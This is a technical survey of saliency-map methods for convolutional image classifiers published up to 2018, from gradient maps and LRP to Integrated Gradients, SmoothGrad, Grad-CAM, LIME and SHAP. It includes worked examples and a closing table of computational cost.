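# Testing saliency maps for image classifiers, 2016 to 2018

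## Saliency maps up to 2015 and the difficulty of checking them

A saliency map scores each pixel of an image by its importance to one output of an image classifier. People usually view it as a heatmap beside the original image, with brighter areas marking higher scores. Researchers began to compute such maps for large neural networks in 2013, and by 2015 they had at least five methods. Two methods can give different maps for the same image and network, so several studies between 2016 and 2018 tried to find out which maps to trust.

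### The network and its gradient

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one number for each class, such as "dog" or "tennis ball". The classifiers in this literature are mostly convolutional neural networks, which compute those numbers in a series of layers. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small grid of weights. The layer slides each filter across its input, and at each position it multiplies the values under the filter by the weights and adds up the products. The sums form a new array called a feature map. The first layer of the network in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) has 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels and takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces every negative number in the feature maps with zero. Many networks also have max-pooling layers,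 which keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

The last layer produces the class scores, or logits. A softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Saliency methods usually start from the score. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) preferred the score to the probability when searching for images that produce a high output for a class, because the probability of a class can also rise when the scores of other classes fall.

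The gradient of a class score with respect to the image contains one number for each pixel and colour channel. Each number measures how fast the score would rise if that value increased slightly. Backpropagation computes all of these numbers in a single pass from the output back to the input. Each layer multiplies the derivatives it receives from the layer after it by its own local derivative and passes the result to the layer before it. Training uses the same procedure to compute derivatives with respect to the weights and then adjusts them, whereas a saliency map is computed with the weights fixed and uses derivatives with respect to the pixels.

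### Three backward passes

The gradient map is based on an analogy with a linear model. If the score of class *c* were a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any one image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score at that image. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each derivative, kept the largest of the three colour channels for every pixel, and plotted the result. A high value marks a pixel where a small change would change the score a lot.

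They expected such pixels to lie on the object, so they used the maps to locate objects. They fed each map to a segmentation algorithm, drew a box around the resulting segment and entered the boxes in the localisation contest of the 2013 ImageNet challenge. Their network had learned from image labels alone, without boxes, and their error was 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner. The maps evidently carry information about where objects are, but the contest could not show whether they mark the pixels on which the network relied.

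Zeiler and Fergus wanted instead to see which pattern in an image excites a given unit deep inside a network. They ran the image forward, set all other activations in the chosen layer to zero, and sent the remaining one back down through a reversed network, called a deconvolutional network or deconvnet. At each layer, the deconvnet first undoes the pooling by putting values back where the maxima had been, using positions recorded as "switches" during the forward pass. It then applies a ReLU to the signal and filters it with flipped copies of the original filters. Simonyan and colleagues showed that these steps match ordinary backpropagation except at the ReLU.

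Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined the two treatments of the ReLU and named the result guided backpropagation. The table compares the three rules for a single unit. The unit's input is 2 or −1 in the forward pass, and the signal it receives from the layer above is 3 or −3 in the backward pass.

| Forward input | Signal from above | Gradient: passes if the forward input is positive | Deconvnet: passes if the signal is positive | Guided backpropagation: passes if both are positive |
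|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Springenberg and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation because the deconvnet worked poorly on their network. The network had no max-pooling, so the deconvnet had no switches to use, and it produced no recognisable structure for the higher layers. Guided backpropagation produced sharp pictures for those layers by blocking every negative signal, which comes from a neuron that lowers the activation under study.

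Neither the deconvnet nor guided backpropagation computes a true gradient, as their inventors acknowledged. Suppose a pixel of value 2 feeds two identical ReLU units with weight 1, and the outputs of these units enter the class score with weights 3 and −3. The two effects cancel, so the pixel has no influence on the score, and its gradient is 3 − 3 = 0. Guided backpropagation and the deconvnet both drop the −3 and give the pixel a saliency of 3. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists the inability to identify negative influence on the output as a clear drawback of both methods.

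### Covering up part of the picture

Zeiler and Fergus also published a method that needs no backward pass. They moved a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position. The probability drops where the square hides something that mattered to the classification. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball".

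In a second photograph, of a car, the strongest feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to text on the bodywork, while the class probability depended most on the wheel. The part of an image that activates a prominent feature map can therefore differ from the part that determines the class. Zeiler and Fergus also used occlusion to check the deconvnet. When the square covered the region shown in a deconvnet picture, the activity of the corresponding feature map fell sharply, and they took this as validation of their other pictures. This is an early example of using one method to validate another, and they illustrated it with three photographs.

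The advantage of occlusion is that it measures an actual change in the output. But it is slow, because the network must run again for each position of the square, and the result depends on what covers the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) note in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* that a grey box may hide a flower well but will hardly mask a grey road or the fur of a koala.

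### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach and colleagues objected to gradients for a more basic reason. The gradient at an image describes how the score would change and has no direct relation to the score itself, which they wanted to divide among the pixels. For example, if an image has two pixels, *a* = 0 and *b* = 5, and its score is 10*a* + *b*, the gradient is 10 for the first pixel and 1 for the second, but their contributions to the score of 5 are 0 and 5. The two maps rank the pixels in opposite order, although each is correct for what it measures. Signed values meant to measure each pixel's contribution to the score are called attributions.

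Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), treats the output as a quantity of "relevance" and distributes it backwards. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions, so the total stays the same from layer to layer down to the pixels. Let $x_i$ be the activation of a lower unit and $w_{ij}$ the weight of its connection to an upper unit *j*. The lower unit contributes $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$, and the upper unit's total input $z_j$ is the sum of these contributions plus a constant bias. If unit *j* has a relevance of 6 and receives inputs of 4 and −1 with no bias, the total input is 3 and the shares of relevance are 4/3 × 6 = 8 and −1/3 × 6 = −2. The shares still add up to 6, and the negative share marks evidence against the class.

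Trouble starts when the inputs nearly cancel. With inputs of 4 and −3.9 the total is 0.1, and the shares explode to 240 and −234. The epsilon rule therefore adds a small stabilising constant ε to the denominator, with the same sign as the total:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z_j)} \, R_j$$

$R_i$ and $R_j$ are the relevances of the lower and upper units, and the sign of zero counts as positive. With ε = 1, the very large shares shrink to about 21.8 and −21.3. They no longer sum to 6 because the stabiliser absorbs part of the relevance, as a bias term can also do. Later work found that for ReLU networks, ignoring ε, the rule is equivalent to the gradient multiplied by the input, up to a scaling factor.

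Bach and colleagues define LRP by its constraints, which many different rules satisfy. They offer another rule, which treats positive and negative inputs separately. They also construct a rule that conserves relevance perfectly but makes little sense, because it gives every pixel the same sign as the prediction, so no pixel can count as evidence against it. A map whose scores add up correctly may therefore be a poor account of the decision.

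### Why a map is hard to check

Suppose that a saliency map for a photograph of an aeroplane marks the sky. The classifier may rely on blue sky, which often surrounds aeroplanes in training photographs, or the method may have put the scores in the wrong place. Bach and colleagues encountered this case with an older type of classifier that was not a neural network. They leaned towards the first explanation because other researchers had already suspected such an effect in the same collection of photographs. This inference is sensible, but it depends on knowledge from outside the map.

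In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) reported that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate faults in the model, faults in the attribution method, and artefacts created by altering the image. A low score on such a test could therefore come from any of the three.

Ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of the right answer, would resolve this, but the term covers two things. One is which pixels a classifier *should* have used, which people can state, for instance by drawing a box around the dog. The other is which pixels it *did* use, which nobody knows for an ordinary trained network. The first is a weak substitute for the second. For example, on handwritten digits, LRP assigned strong positive scores to the blank gap at the top of a 4. This was reasonable, since a stroke across the gap would turn the digit into a 9. But if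 an outline of the digit were taken as the right answer, those pixels would count as mistakes.

Mathematics does not determine a unique map either. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, but the map explains only one score, and Wang and colleagues point out that infinitely many sets of attributions add up to the same score. Ten years after the first gradient maps, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) still say in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* that evaluation is hard because there is no ground truth.

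### Faithful maps and plausible maps

With no standard way to measure the quality of saliency maps, researchers judged them by how they looked. The case for guided backpropagation in 2014 rested largely on its cleaner and sharper images. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a review of the field, says a major limitation of visualisation methods is that their own authors typically judge them by eye.

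*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations from faithful ones. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. The paper is about language models, but the distinction also applies to image classifiers. A saliency map can have either property without the other. A crisp outline of the dog may have nothing to do with the decision, and a messy scatter of dots may reflect it accurately. The paper considers the worst case to be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, such as one that persuades a judge who must weigh a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

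Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and would not need one. Nor does better performance by users show that an explanation is faithful. They imagine a heatmap over a text that marks random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model, but the heatmap would not reflect its reasoning. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) showed that visual inspection alone can favour compelling pictures that are insensitive to the model and its training data. Guided backpropagation was among the methods that failed a test with random weights.

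Jacovi and Goldberg would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and inputs, than label it faithful or unfaithful. They argue that any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it misleads.

The tests that followed dealt with the missing ground truth in different ways. A deletion test removes pixels in the order the map ranks them and measures how fast the unchanged network's score falls. Tests with object annotations measure whether the high scores lie inside a region that people have marked as the object. The axiomatic approach sets out properties that every attribution should have. One such property is that the scores add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for a neutral baseline, such as a black picture. Sensitivity-n extends this requirement to groups of *n* pixels, whose scores must add up to the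 change in output when those pixels are removed. Input invariance requires the map to stay the same when the experimenter shifts the encoding of the image and adjusts the network to cancel the shift. Other researchers built data for which they knew in advance which pixels a network had to use. Remove And Retrain, or ROAR, deletes the top-ranked pixels from the images, trains a new network on the modified images, and measures its accuracy. The weight randomization test compares a trained network's map with the map after random values replace some or all of the weights. The label randomization test compares maps from a network trained on true labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels.

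## The methods published from 2016 to 2018

Most of the maps in these tests came from methods newer than the five described so far. Researchers published more than a dozen of these newer methods between 2016 and 2018, usually to fix a particular defect of gradients, guided backpropagation or occlusion. In the formulas below, $x$ is the image, $x_i$ is one of its $n$ input values, $S_c(x)$ is the score of class *c*, and $R_i$ is the attribution of $x_i$.

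### Gradient × Input, and sensitivity versus contribution

The simplest of the new methods multiplies each derivative by the value of the input it belongs to:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, reported that multiplying the gradient by the input improved gradient maps substantially, supporting the claim with pictures. The product approximates how far the score would fall if the input value dropped to zero, and computing it takes one forward and one backward pass. In ReLU networks, it is also a fast substitute for LRP's epsilon rule.

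The multiplication also changes what the map measures. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues give an example with two investments. Suppose a linear model predicts an investor's capital in ten years as $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the sums invested. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar earns almost ten times as much in $x_2$. If $x_1$ is 100,000 dollars and $x_2$ is 1,000, the final capital is 115,000 dollars, with 105,000 from $x_1$ and 10,000 from $x_2$. (The paper prints 1,000 for the last figure, but its total requires 10,000.) The gradient therefore ranks $x_2$ first, while Gradient × Input ranks $x_1$ first.

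Both rankings are correct, as with Bach and colleagues' two pixels. The gradient measures sensitivity to small changes, and Gradient × Input measures contribution to the output, compared with an input of zero. Someone needs sensitivities to flip a classification with the smallest possible change to the image, and contributions to find which pixels produced the score. Ancona and colleagues call the two kinds of map local and global attributions, and note that they agree only when the model is linear.

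The contributions in the investment model are indisputable because each derivative is constant between zero and the input's current value. In a deep network, the derivatives change over that range. Gradient × Input extrapolates to a distant point using only the derivatives at the image, so its result may be very inaccurate.

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out two further side effects of using the product on images. An input of zero always receives an attribution of zero, so if zero encodes black, the map of a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball, even when the classifier correctly recognises it. The map can also look sharp merely because the photograph is sharp, since an edge between black and white in the image produces an edge in the map even where the gradient has none.

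### DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients

Multiplying by the input does not help where the gradient itself is zero. In a second paper, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate this with a small network that computes

$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - i_1 - i_2)$$

When both inputs are 0, the output is 0. When both are 1, the output is 1 and the ReLU is off, so a small change to either input has no effect. The gradient is therefore zero, and so is Gradient × Input. Occlusion also fails, because the output stays at 1 if only one input drops to 0. All three methods assign the inputs zero importance, although the output would be 0 without them. Researchers call this problem saturation.

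Both papers by Shrikumar and colleagues present DeepLIFT, which avoids saturation by comparing the image with a baseline they call the reference. DeepLIFT runs the network on both and records the difference in each unit's activation. It then works backwards from the difference in the score. At a linear step, an input contributes its difference times its weight. At a ReLU, the Rescale rule uses the ratio of the output difference to the input difference in place of the derivative.

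With $i_1 = i_2 = 0$ as the baseline, the input to the ReLU in the example falls from 1 to −1, and its output falls from 1 to 0. The ratio of the change in output to the change in input is (−1)/(−2) = ½, whereas the derivative was 0. Both $i_1$ and $i_2$ rise by 1. Each enters the ReLU with weight −1, and the ReLU's output is then weighted by −1, so each contributes 1 × (−1) × ½ × (−1) = ½. The two contributions add up to 1, the full change in the network's output. DeepLIFT thus satisfies completeness, which Shrikumar and colleagues call summation-to-delta.

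Ancona and colleagues condense the procedure into a formula that resembles Gradient × Input:

$$R_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \cdot \frac{\partial^{g} S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad g = \frac{f(z) - f(\bar{z})}{z - \bar{z}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the baseline, $f$ is the activation function of a unit, and $z$ and $\bar{z}$ are the unit's inputs for the image and the baseline. The symbol $\partial^g$ means ordinary backpropagation with the ratio $g$ in place of each derivative of $f$. In a ReLU network with a baseline of zero and no bias terms, the formula gives the same result as Gradient × Input. Most networks have biases, and in those networks the two results can differ considerably.

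Gradient × Input and DeepLIFT behave differently near thresholds. Suppose a unit has output $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$. At $x = 9.9$ the output is 0, and Gradient × Input gives $x$ an attribution of 0. At $x = 10.1$ the output is only 0.1, but the attribution jumps to 10.1, and the bias of −10 accounts for the difference. With a baseline of zero, DeepLIFT gives $x$ an attribution of 0.1, which grows smoothly as $x$ increases. DeepLIFT needs one forward pass for the image, one for the baseline and a single backward pass.

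Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, also starts from a baseline but leaves backpropagation unaltered. They wanted any two networks with identical outputs to receive identical maps, which DeepLIFT does not guarantee. Their method fades the image in gradually from the baseline, computes the ordinary gradient at every stage, and multiplies the average gradient by the difference between image and baseline:

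$$R_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x})\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The variable $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the full image. In the saturated example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second half. The average is ½, so each input again receives ½. The attributions also satisfy completeness.

A computer approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps, each of which requires one forward and one backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5 per cent of the right value, though a translation model required 100 to 1,000. Users can check the approximation through completeness, and should use more steps if the attributions do not add up to roughly the difference between the two scores.

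Both methods require the user to choose a baseline, and the map depends on the choice. For object recognition, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image because it contains no objects and the network usually gives it a score near zero. They acknowledge that an image of random noise also contains no objects, and that black may simply give cleaner pictures of edges. With a black baseline, black pixels again receive no attribution. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against, and for DNA sequences they sometimes averaged the results over several baselines.

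### Averaging over noisy copies

Smilkov and colleagues addressed a more visible defect, the noise in gradient maps of photographs, which scatters bright pixels over the whole image. To find a cause, they gradually changed a photograph into a slightly altered copy that looks the same to a person. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated strongly. The gradient at a single image may therefore reflect meaningless local variations in the function the network computes.

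Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image several times, computes a gradient map for each noisy copy, and averages the maps:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} M_i(x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

$M_i$ is the value of the original map at input *i*, $N$ is the number of copies, and each $\epsilon_k$ is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The same averaging works for other kinds of map, including Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. Smilkov and colleagues recommend setting $\sigma$ to 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. With 50 copies, a map requires 50 forward and 50 backward passes.

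SmoothGrad's developers chose these settings by eye and judged the results the same way, on about 200 images. They acknowledged that the scattered pixels might accurately show what the network uses. If so, SmoothGrad hides some of that information. Strictly speaking, it explains a smoothed version of the network, whose score for any image is the original network's average score over noisy copies of that image.

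SmoothGrad has two variants that behave quite differently. SmoothGrad-Squared squares every value before it takes the average. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, call it an unpublished variant, but they note that the public SmoothGrad code computes it by default. VarGrad, which Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018, takes the variance of the values instead of their mean:

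$$R_i^{\text{SG-SQ}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} M_i(x+\epsilon_k)^2, \qquad R_i^{\text{Var}} = \mathrm{Var}_k\big[M_i(x+\epsilon_k)\big]$$

The table shows what the three formulas do with the derivatives of three imaginary pixels, each measured in four noisy copies.

| Derivatives in four noisy copies | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| 3, −3, 3, −3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
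| 4, 2, 4, 2 | 3 | 10 | 1 |

SmoothGrad assigns zero to the pixel whose derivative keeps changing sign, because the positive and negative values cancel. VarGrad assigns its highest score to this pixel and zero to the one with a steady derivative. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes VarGrad as highlighting inputs whose gradient is locally unstable. SmoothGrad-Squared assigns high scores to large derivatives, whether they are steady or change sign. It always equals VarGrad plus the square of SmoothGrad, which follows from the expansion of the variance in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018).

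Published definitions sometimes differ, so comparing results requires checking which one each study used. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) defines SmoothGrad-Squared as the square of the average. That version gives the second pixel in the table a score of 0 instead of 9, and it always ranks the pixels in the same order as the absolute values of SmoothGrad. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* takes the absolute value of each gradient before averaging, which would give the second pixel a SmoothGrad score of 3. Hooker and colleagues used 15 noisy copies and approximated Integrated Gradients with 25 steps, so averaging Integrated Gradients over noise took 375 forward and backward passes for each image.

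### Maps from the last convolutional layer

Guided backpropagation produces sharp maps, but they hardly depend on the class being explained. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for "cat" and "dog" look nearly the same. Several groups therefore took their saliency maps from the last convolutional layer instead of tracing the score back to single pixels. The feature maps in that layer respond to recognisable things, such as parts of objects, and still roughly preserve position.

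Class activation mapping, or CAM, appeared online in December 2015 and at a conference in 2016. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) describes a network in which the last convolutional layer leads almost directly to the class scores. The network averages each feature map over all positions and adds up the averages with one weight per feature map and class. CAM uses the same weights but leaves out the averaging over positions:

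$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{u,v} A_{uv}^k, \qquad L^c_{uv} = \sum_k w_k^c A_{uv}^k$$

$A^k_{uv}$ is the activation of feature map *k* at position (*u*, *v*), $Z$ is the number of positions, and $L^c$ is the resulting map for class *c*. Apart from any bias term, the average of the map equals the class score, so CAM divides the score among positions without approximation. It needs only a forward pass. However, it works only with this architecture, so other networks need rebuilding and retraining. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) report in *Grad-CAM* that this raised the share of images whose top label was wrong from 30.38 to 33.40 per cent for VGG-16, a widely used network at the time.

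Grad-CAM removes this restriction by obtaining the weights from gradients. The weight of a feature map is the average derivative of the class score with respect to all its positions. A ReLU then removes negative values from the weighted sum:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{u,v} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{uv}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Suppose two feature maps have weights 2 and −1. At a position where their activations are 3 and 1, the weighted sum is 5. At another position, where the activations are 1 and 4, the sum is −2, which the ReLU changes to 0. Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because negative values probably belong to other classes in the picture. In a network built for CAM, Grad-CAM's gradient weights equal the CAM weights up to a constant factor, so the two methods give the same map except for the ReLU.

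Grad-CAM takes one forward pass and a backward pass that stops at the last convolutional layer, so it needs far less computation than occlusion. Its maps for "cat" and "dog" mark different animals, but they are coarse. In VGG-16 the map has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell corresponds to 16 by 16 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. Averaging the derivatives also loses information, because if a feature map raises the score in one place and lowers it in another, the two effects can cancel.

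To recover fine detail, Selvaraju and colleagues enlarged the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image and multiplied it pixel by pixel with the guided backpropagation map:

$$R^{\text{Guided Grad-CAM}} = L^{c}_{\text{enlarged}} \odot R^{\text{guided backpropagation}}$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Guided Grad-CAM shows the cat's stripes and leaves out the dog. But all the detail within the highlighted region comes from guided backpropagation, and Shrikumar and colleagues object that the combination therefore also misses negative influences.

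Excitation backpropagation addresses the same problem with a rule close to LRP. Zhang, Lin and colleagues introduced it in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016). A unit passes its share of probability down to the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions, but only through positive weights:

$$P_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i\, w_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'}\, w_{i'j}^{+}}\, P_j$$

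$P_i$ and $P_j$ are the probabilities of the lower and upper units, $a_i$ is the activation of the lower unit, and $w_{ij}^{+}$ is the weight between them, or zero if the weight is negative. If three inputs contribute 4, 2 and −1 to a unit, they receive two thirds, one third and none of its probability. Positive and negative inputs cannot cancel, so the rule needs no stabiliser to keep the shares from becoming extremely large. The pass usually ends at an intermediate layer and gives a coarse map.

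Because the rule ignores evidence against a class, maps for different classes can still look alike. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a contrastive version, which computes a second map for an artificial "not this class" unit and subtracts it from the first. This unit's incoming weights have the opposite signs. Selvaraju and colleagues report that the contrastive version runs more slowly than Grad-CAM and works only for networks that classify images.

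### Simple models and shared credit: LIME and SHAP

The methods so far need access to the inside of the network. Occlusion does not, but its results depend on the size of the square, and it tests only one region at a time. Newer perturbation methods hide many combinations of regions and usually measure the class probability, written $f_c$ below, instead of the score.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin presented LIME in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). The name stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. For a photograph, LIME first divides the image into patches of similar colour, called superpixels. It creates many altered copies in which a random selection of patches is greyed out, and records the probability of the class for each copy. Then it fits a linear model $g$ that predicts the probability from a list of ones and zeros, where one means that a patch is visible:

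$$\min_g \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f_c(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad g(z') = w_0 + \sum_k w_k z'_k$$

Each $z$ is an altered copy and $z'$ is its list of ones and zeros. The factor $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises models that use many patches. The coefficients $w_k$ form the map. Suppose an image has two patches and the probability is 0.9 with both visible, 0.7 with only the first, 0.3 with only the second, and 0.1 with neither. Ignoring the penalty, the best model has coefficients of 0.6 and 0.2 and fits all four values exactly. A linear model rarely fits a real network's outputs exactly, and the coefficients then depend on the sampling, the weighting and the division into patches.

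LIME requires a forward pass for each altered copy, and it commonly uses hundreds or thousands of copies. Sundararajan and colleagues credit LIME with treating networks alike if they have the same outputs. They object to the amount of computation it requires for images, and they warn that the output may barely change between the original and any of the altered copies, so saturation can still hide an important input.

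Lundberg and Lee gave the weighting a firmer basis in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). Their method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit among players. Imagine that the inputs join one after another. Each receives the change in the output at the moment it joins, and the Shapley value is the average of these changes over all possible orders:

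$$R_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \Big[ v\big(B_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}\big) - v\big(B_i^{\pi}\big) \Big]$$

Here $\pi$ runs over the $n!$ orders, $B_i^{\pi}$ is the set of inputs that join before *i*, and $v$ is the output when only the inputs in a set are present. The missing inputs take values from a baseline or from other images.

Attribution methods can divide credit differently for a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. With $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero, the output rises from 0 to 1 only when both inputs have changed from the baseline. Shapley values credit this rise to whichever input changes second and average over the two possible orders, so each input gets ½. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller input along the straight path from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues regard the choice between these answers as somewhat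 subjective. Shrikumar and colleagues preferred an even split, and in 2017 they added a second rule to DeepLIFT, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately and also gives each input ½. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, like Integrated Gradients, credits only $x_1$.

Calculating exact Shapley values for photographs takes too much computation. Sundararajan and colleagues calculate that a single ordering of the pixels takes 10,000 calls to the network for an image of 100 by 100 pixels. Lundberg and Lee offered two approximations. Kernel SHAP works like LIME, but weights the samples so that the regression coefficients estimate Shapley values. DeepSHAP builds on DeepLIFT, which divides the difference between the network's output and its baseline output among the inputs, in the same additive form, as *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) explains.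 DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT attributions over several baselines, and *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes the results as approximate Shapley values.

### Finding the region that matters

Fong and Vedaldi turned the search for important pixels into an optimisation problem. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017), they looked for the smallest region whose removal makes the class probability collapse. A mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel $p$, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it, for instance with a blurred version of the picture. The program adjusts the mask to minimise

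$$f_c\big(\Phi(x, m)\big) + \lambda_1 \sum_p (1 - m_p) + \lambda_2 \, T(m)$$

$\Phi(x,m)$ is the altered image, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of two penalties. The sum penalises large deletions, and $T(m)$ penalises ragged masks. Without the second penalty, the search would find scattered patterns that disrupt the network's output without hiding anything meaningful. Fong and Vedaldi also kept the mask at a low resolution and shifted it randomly during the search. The final map shows where $m$ is small. The method finds the shape of the region, so nobody has to choose the size of a square. But each image takes about 300 rounds of adjustment, each with a forward and a backward pass.

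Dabkowski and Gal moved this computation into training. In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017), they trained a second network, the masker, to draw the mask for any image and class. The training objective rewarded masks that let the classifier recognise the class in the kept region but not in the rest of the image. Further penalties favoured small, smooth masks. After training, producing a map takes a single forward pass through the masker. But the masker has also learned from other images where objects of a class tend to be, so a good outline of an object may reflect this learning as well as the classifier's use of the pixels.

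RISE, by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), avoids both gradients and training. Its name abbreviates "randomized input sampling for explanation". The program covers the image with thousands of random masks, which it makes by enlarging small grids of zeros and ones. It then gives each pixel the average probability of the class over the masks that leave the pixel visible:

$$R_p = \frac{1}{N \cdot E[M]} \sum_{k=1}^{N} f_c(x \odot M_k)\, M_k(p)$$

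$M_k$ is the *k*-th mask, $M_k(p)$ is its value at pixel *p*, and $E[M]$ is the average value of a mask. If the class probability tends to be high whenever the dog's face shows, the face receives high values. Unlike LIME, RISE does not need to divide the image into superpixels. It requires one forward pass per mask, and Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for the deeper ResNet-50.

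### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues questioned the gradient even for linear models. In *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (2017), they argued that a weight partly serves to cancel irrelevant variation in the data, so it need not point to the part of the input that carries information about the output. They therefore estimated, for each unit, how its inputs vary together with its output over the training images. For a linear unit with inputs $x$, weights $w$ and output $y = w^T x$, this pattern is

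$$a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(x, y)}{\mathrm{var}(y)}$$

PatternNet and PatternAttribution both estimate a pattern $a$ for each unit. For ReLU units, they make the estimate separately for the cases in which the unit is on. PatternNet runs an ordinary backward pass with $a$ in place of the weights $w$ and shows the part of the image to which the network responds. PatternAttribution uses the product $w \odot a$ and shows how much each input contributes. Once the patterns are estimated, each map takes one forward and one backward pass. Unlike the gradient methods, both methods need access to the training data to estimate the patterns.

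### Running costs

The number of passes is a fair measure of running time for a given network, although a backward pass takes somewhat longer than a forward pass. The number for sampling methods depends on settings the user can change.

| Method | Year | Mechanism | Passes for one map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 2016 | Derivative times input value | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 2016, 2017 | Differences from a baseline, passed back layer by layer | 2 forward, 1 backward |
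| Integrated Gradients | 2017 | Average gradient between baseline and image | 20 to 300 forward and as many backward |
| SmoothGrad | 2017 | Mean of gradient maps over noisy copies | About 50 forward, 50 backward |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad | 2018 | Mean square or variance of the same maps | As for SmoothGrad; 15 of each in Hooker and colleagues' tests |
| CAM | 2016 | Feature maps weighted by the output layer | 1 forward, after any retraining |
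| Grad-CAM | 2016 | Feature maps weighted by average gradients | 1 forward, 1 partial backward |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 2016 | Grad-CAM times guided backpropagation | 1 forward, 1 partial and 1 full backward |
| Excitation backpropagation | 2016 | Probability passed down through positive weights | 1 forward, 1 partial backward; an extra backward pass for the contrastive version |
| LIME | 2016 | Linear model fitted to copies with hidden patches | Hundreds or thousands forward |
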